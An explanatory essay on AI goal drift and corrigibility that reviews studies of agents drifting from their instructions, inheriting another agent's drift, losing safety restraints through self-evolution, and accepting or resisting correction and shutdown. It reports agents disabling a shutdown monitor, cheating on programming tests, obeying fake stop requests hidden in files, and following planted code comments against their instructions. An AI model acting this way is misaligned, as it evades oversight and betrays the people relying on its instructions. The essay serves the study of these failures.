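This supports Goertzel's hope of raising an AI well more than anything he offers himself. As with children, explaining the reasons for a rule seems to work better than drilling the rule. But the resulting character still has gaps. Even Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so it had not fully taken on the character. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out situations in which the model would choose to do something catastrophic.

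Some of these methods generalized much better than others, and Kutasov and colleagues say that even those that work now could become less effective as models become more capable, though they have seen no sign of this so far. That uncertainty is a problem for the idea of raising an open-ended AI well and then letting it develop freely, because such an AI would eventually move beyond every situation it was prepared for.

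## What happens when goals drift

A good upbringing protects people only as long as the AI keeps what it learned. Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal people gave it or the one it started with. Goertzel expects an AI to leave its first goals behind and isn't much troubled by this. Sheth and colleagues think nobody can certify a system for long if it keeps changing. Drift could justify either attitude, because it can lead an AI away from a bad goal or a good one.

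### Which AIs gain from drift

Suppose an AI with a good goal has a 1% chance each month of leaving it. The chance that it leaves the goal within five years is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. Developers who watched it closely for only the first three months would see a change about 3% of the time.

An AI with a bad goal has the same 45% chance of leaving it. But the change helps people only if the new goal is better and the AI adopts it before doing irreversible harm. Suppose an AI with a bad goal has a 2% chance each month of doing such harm, while one with a good goal never does any. The table shows the chance of irreversible harm within five years.

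| | Starts with a good goal | Starts with a bad goal |
|---|---|---|
| The goal never changes | 0% | 70% |
| The goal drifts, and 1 in 10 new goals is good | 18% | 69% |
| The goal drifts, and 9 in 10 new goals are good | 2% | 57% |

If most new goals are bad, drift barely helps an AI that started with bad goals and does a lot of damage to one that started with good goals. It would then reduce overall risk only if more than about 93% of AIs started with bad goals. If most new goals are good, drift reduces overall risk if more than about one in seven do. The case for changeable goals therefore depends on whether drift tends to lead to good goals and on how often developers get the first goal wrong.

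The risk from drift also grows over time. An AI that keeps changing can always leave a good goal, but nobody can undo the harm it then does, so over a long enough period even the 2% chance would approach certainty unless people stepped in. The figures also assume that both AIs drift equally easily. A maximizer that guards its goal would avoid drifting if it could, even when the goal is bad and people would most want it to change.

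### A fund manager under pressure

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) reports the first careful measurements of goal drift. In the study, four language models from 2024 each ran a simulated investment fund, one at a time. The agent's instructions were either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter, it read the news and bought or sold stocks. Emails from unhappy investors and articles about successful rivals then put pressure on it to pursue the other goal, though none contained an order to change goals.

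The score for drift through actions measures how much pressure from people reduces the share of available money that an agent puts into suitable stocks. An agent that invests 80% when nobody disturbs it and 60% under pressure scores 0.2, and the maximum is 1. Over 20 runs for each model, average final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions.

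Much of this drift disappeared when the instructions added that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other completely. The original instructions had left room for interpretation. Few people would call it a breakdown if a human manager told to maximize profits also started to care about emissions after a year of angry letters from investors.

In a harder test, the agent's goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to make profits until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy warned about systems that treat means as ends, and this test checks for an early form of that mistake. The test needed a second score for omissions because an agent can also fail by keeping stocks it should have sold. If 30% of the portfolio is still in polluting companies at the end, compared with 5% in an undisturbed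 run, the score is the difference, 0.25.

Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, GPT-4o mini after only 16 quarters of profit-making. Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it kept a few that it should have sold. The agents generally failed more by keeping the wrong stocks than by buying them, so a monitor that checked only purchases would have missed much of the drift.

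Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause. When they replaced the profit-making period with a meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift went away, so the length of the record wasn't the main cause. When they kept the period but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, the agents drifted more with each additional reply. This suggests that they were copying their earlier conduct, although most of the statistical relationships behind this explanation weren't significant.

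If the explanation is right, these agents kept making profits because of something like habit, not because they had come to value profit. Their fault would then be that they changed too little, which is nearly the opposite of an open-ended mind outgrowing its aims. But the habit extended to how the agents described themselves. When the experimenters asked GPT-4o mini at the end what its goal was, it named the wrong one in a large majority of the runs that combined the return to the old goal with outside pressure.

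### Drift passed on to another agent

Newer models do much better in the same fund. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested seven of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a more explicit version of the instructions. Apart from small fluctuations, none of the seven drifted over 30 quarters of pressure, though GPT-4o mini still did.

The experimenters then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had them manage the fund for another ten quarters. Their instructions were still to maximize profits. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Gemini and Sonnet that reason before answering often recognized the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently got the fund back on course, and in a longer test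 with a change of goal partway through, only GPT-5.1 did.

Companies increasingly divide long jobs among several agents, or have one agent continue from another's notes. An agent that never drifts when it starts fresh may still adopt the drifted goals of a weaker one. Testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal this.

Menon and colleagues also simulated an emergency room in which the agent was instructed to treat insured patients before uninsured ones. The administration sent messages pressing it to treat the sickest first, and each critical patient had a 20% chance of dying at every step. Most of the newer models followed their instructions fairly well, and most also returned to them after taking over from an agent that had drifted.

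By the study's measure this was a success, because the score counts the pairs of patients whose order violates the instructions. But most people would prefer a nurse who drifted from those instructions, and drift would improve the agent here too. A low drift score means that an agent is obedient, and the value of that depends on how good its instructions are.

### A preference underneath

If drift had no direction, an agent would abandon any instruction about as easily as its opposite. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models that wrote software. Each agent had 12 tasks, in random order, and a file of instructions that favored one value over another. For example, the file might tell the agent to write passwords directly into the code for convenience, while comments in the code, apparently from a security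 reviewer, told programmers never to do this. In the reverse version, the file demanded security and the comments argued for convenience. The other pairs set usefulness against privacy and efficiency against security. The experimenters ran every version ten times with each model, and also tested each set of instructions without the opposing comments.

GPT-5 mini was the clearest case. When instructed to skip a security check to save time, it obeyed at first, but under pressure from comments it was breaking the instruction in every run by the ninth task. When instructed to leave personal data in user records, it complied without the comments and almost always refused with them. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted from its instructions when the comments favored privacy. Neither model drifted much when the instructions protected security or privacy and the comments opposed them.

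So an agent may have a more stable preference underneath the goal that drifts. Its instructions are recent and its trained values are older, and under pressure it goes back to the older ones, much as someone on a strict diet goes back to their usual meals. The fund managers fit this picture in two ways. All four of the older models drifted further from profits toward lower emissions than from lower emissions toward profits. The messages also worked best when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which are qualities that developers train into models, and worked less well as blunt demands. (Arike and colleagues caution that the messages for one side may simply have been better written.)

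Some of the difference could come from the arguments rather than the agents' values. A comment warning of large fines from a privacy regulator is also new information about what the company wants, and a sensible programmer might conclude that the instructions were out of date. It is hard to invent an equally convincing warning against privacy. Every pair of values in the experiment also included at least one related to safety, so we don't know whether agents drift in a consistent direction on neutral questions, such as whether code should be short or fast.

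If the preferences are real, they are some evidence that drift can tend toward goals that are good for people, as Goertzel's plan required. But the direction appears to come from how developers trained these models, not from intelligence itself. The third model, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from privacy when the comments encouraged it to, and a stronger system with the same training might do the same. An agent whose drift always leads back to the same values also isn't very open-ended. It is more predictable than its changing behavior suggests, and it may be harder for people to change.

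Drift in a good direction can still be exploited. Saebo and colleagues point out that anyone able to add comments to the code could make up a security scare and get the agent to ignore legitimate instructions.

### Agents that change themselves

The agents in these experiments drifted within a single job, and their next job would have started from the same model. Other agents learn from their own work and carry the results into later jobs. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied four ways they do this: retraining their own model, building up memories, making or collecting tools, and reorganizing the steps of their work.

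In the experiment on memory, a coding agent built on a large Qwen model spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and wrote down strategies that had worked. Nobody attacked or retrained the agent, but when it had access to its notes, it refused only 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% beforehand. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Some of the changes were gradual and others sudden. Models that trained on problems they had set themselves became gradually less safe over 200 steps. A simulated customer service agent seemed stable for 50 rounds. Then it granted a refund to a customer who had no good reason for one, received a high rating, and learned that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, though an inspection at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

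Reorganizing the work had a similar effect. After one system learned to write three answers and choose the best, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In one case, it passed over a program that only printed a message and chose one that contacted an attacker's server, apparently because that answer was more detailed.

In all these cases the agent kept its main aim, such as working code or a satisfied customer, but lost a restraint that nobody was scoring. These results are therefore less relevant to agents whose values develop, as Weinbaum and Veitas imagine, than to agents that learn to pursue the same aim with fewer scruples, which could happen to a maximizer too. They are still a problem for Goertzel's view, because an AI's good upbringing would have to survive years of later learning on the job, and here three rounds of fixing bugs undid much of it.

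The damage was also hard to repair. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original level. Extra safety training for one of the self-trained models raised its share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that a society of agents that keeps evolving with no outside correction cannot stay safe. The argument begins with a standard result of information theory:

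I(V; A_{t+1}) ≤ I(V; A_t)

If the agents learn only from each other, the next generation can't contain more information about human standards of safety than the present one, just as a photocopy of a photocopy can't recover detail lost in the first copy. In symbols, I(V; A_{t+1}) ≤ I(V; A_t), where V is human standards of safety, A_t is the state of all the agents at round t, and I is the information, in bits, that one provides about the other.

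But the formula allows the two sides to be equal. Agents that kept an exact copy of their original principles would lose nothing, so the inequality alone doesn't make decline inevitable. Wang and colleagues also argue that some kinds of safe behavior will become rare, drop out of the data the agents learn from, and then fade. That is plausible, but it depends on assumptions about how the agents choose their data, and a designer might be able to prevent it. Their experiment followed small Qwen agents, which were not very safe to begin with, through 20 rounds of self-improvement. Under attack, the average harmfulness of one version's answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the agents became less truthful.

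### A social network for agents

Moltbook, the social network whose influence may have altered MJ Rathbun's personality file, lets researchers watch many agents affect each other. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers the activity of about 148,000 agents in Moltbook's first month, including more than a million posts. Many agents have a public description of their persona, and the study measured how similar each agent's posts were to its description before and after its most popular post. Of the 9,214 agents with enough data, 71% posted content less similar to their description afterward, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, where 1 would be a perfect match.

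There are several reasons to doubt that the agents changed to please the crowd, as people do. More than half of all posts, 57.2%, were standardized messages for trading a digital token, and on one day in February they made up 96%. An agent that started posting these messages would seem to have lost its persona. There was also no comparison with agents that hadn't had a popular post, and similarity was falling anyway among agents active for at least a week, from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh.

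The agents may not have had much of a persona to lose, either, which would make them a poor test of how goals drift. Feng and colleagues paired posts with the descriptions of randomly chosen agents and found the similarity level that only 5% of these pairs exceeded. When they compared posts with the descriptions of the agents that wrote them, 5.83% exceeded that level, barely more than chance would predict.

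Other research on Moltbook gives little support to the idea that the agents substantially changed each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that individual agents stayed diverse, that influence was short-lived, and that no stable consensus formed. According to research cited in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an agent's behavior depends mainly on its personality file, and a small edit to that file can change the behavior much more than social feedback does. For agents like these, controlling who can edit the file may matter more than controlling whom they talk to.

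Wang and colleagues take a darker view of the same site. They describe agents that joined an invented religion called Crustafarianism and others that applauded a call for machines to break free of human control. But these are a few examples from a million posts. People may also have been behind some of them, since an analysis cited by Feng and colleagues traced many of the site's viral episodes to humans.

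### Accepting a correction and keeping it

People can't correct drift until they notice it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift is hard to notice because the agent gets off course through a series of steps that each look reasonable. Checking the finished work may reveal the problem only after a lot of wasted effort, so the paper proposes training a second agent to watch the first as it works and step in.

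An agent that holds its goals loosely might be the easiest to correct once people notice the drift, but the correction might not last. The agent has little stake in its present goal, so it has little reason to hide a fault or resist retraining. For the same reason, it would have little stake in the new goal. If its goal had a 1% chance of drifting each month, the new goal would be as likely to disappear within five years as the one it replaced.

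Developers want models that accept correction and keep the goals they were given. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a draft code of conduct that Microsoft AI published in September 2026 requires the company's models never to resist correction and never to adopt goals they were not given. A model can meet both requirements only if it is easy to change and can tell authorized changes from unauthorized ones.

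Another of the fund experiments comes closest to testing this. Menon and colleagues had a model maximize profits for 15 quarters, then rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. They kept up the pressure against whichever goal was current. A model passed if it clearly switched to the new goal during the next ten quarters.

The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept making profits, though Sonnet usually switched when it could reason first. Qwen had also been quick to adopt another agent's drift. Menon and colleagues worry that agents that resist drift may also resist correction, but GPT-5.1 resisted drift and still accepted the new goal, perhaps because it kept its habit of following its current instructions.

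That is one experiment with an artificial choice between two goals, and some of the models that failed may not have noticed the change in instructions. Ten quarters is also too short to show that a correction lasts. There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers correct an agent, leave it to work under pressure for a long time, and then check whether it kept the correction and would accept another.

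Research on stopping agents shows what can go wrong if an agent accepts changes too readily. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) interrupted seven models partway through their work with requests to stop. When the models couldn't check who sent a request, those that obeyed genuine requests most reliably were generally also the easiest to stop with a fake one hidden in a file. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4% of genuine requests in one set of tasks, but obeyed 26 of 32 fakes. Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none of the fakes, but ignored nearly half of the genuine requests. When the models could verify a digital signature, Qwen ignored 11.7% of genuine requests. Stopping is simpler than adopting a new goal, but an agent that anyone can talk into a new goal would have the same weakness.

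An agent could instead have a definite goal and a separate reason to let people change it. Thornley's shutdown proposal is one attempt at this, and Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) is another, which also covers changes of goal. Suppose a robot is crossing a room to reach a target and may be asked to shut down on the way. Going straight there and refusing any request is worth 10 to the robot. Making a detour to disable the requests is worth 9. Going straight there but accepting any request is worth only 6, because the robot may never arrive, so a robot that only wants to reach the target will refuse.

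Hudson would score each route as if the robot were going to refuse a request to stop, then add a small bonus, say 0.1, for accepting. Taking the direct route and accepting is then worth 10.1, refusing is worth 10, and the detour is worth at most 9.1, so the robot takes the direct route and stops if someone asks. The robot must consider only the score of its present choice, or it would start to protect its future scores. A large reward for being corrected would be a cruder solution. In a simulation, it led a fruit-picking agent to pass over ripe fruit and look for places where picking the wrong kind would get it corrected.

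Describing the scheme to language models made them much less likely to disable a monitor. Hudson gave three models programming tests that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed an intention to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time without the new goal and 1% of the time with it. With the new goal, they also almost never tried to disguise their reasoning. They still tried to cheat in 92% of cases, so an agent that is open to correction can still badly need it.

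The scheme doesn't guarantee that a correction will last. If people replaced the robot's goal with an ordinary one and forgot to transform the new goal in the same way, the robot would accept that change and might resist the next. An agent also needs some persistence to keep a correction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that the original definition of corrigibility, from Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015, includes a tendency to repair safety measures that break. An agent that cared about nothing for long would let people install an off switch, but it might not tell them if the switch stopped working.
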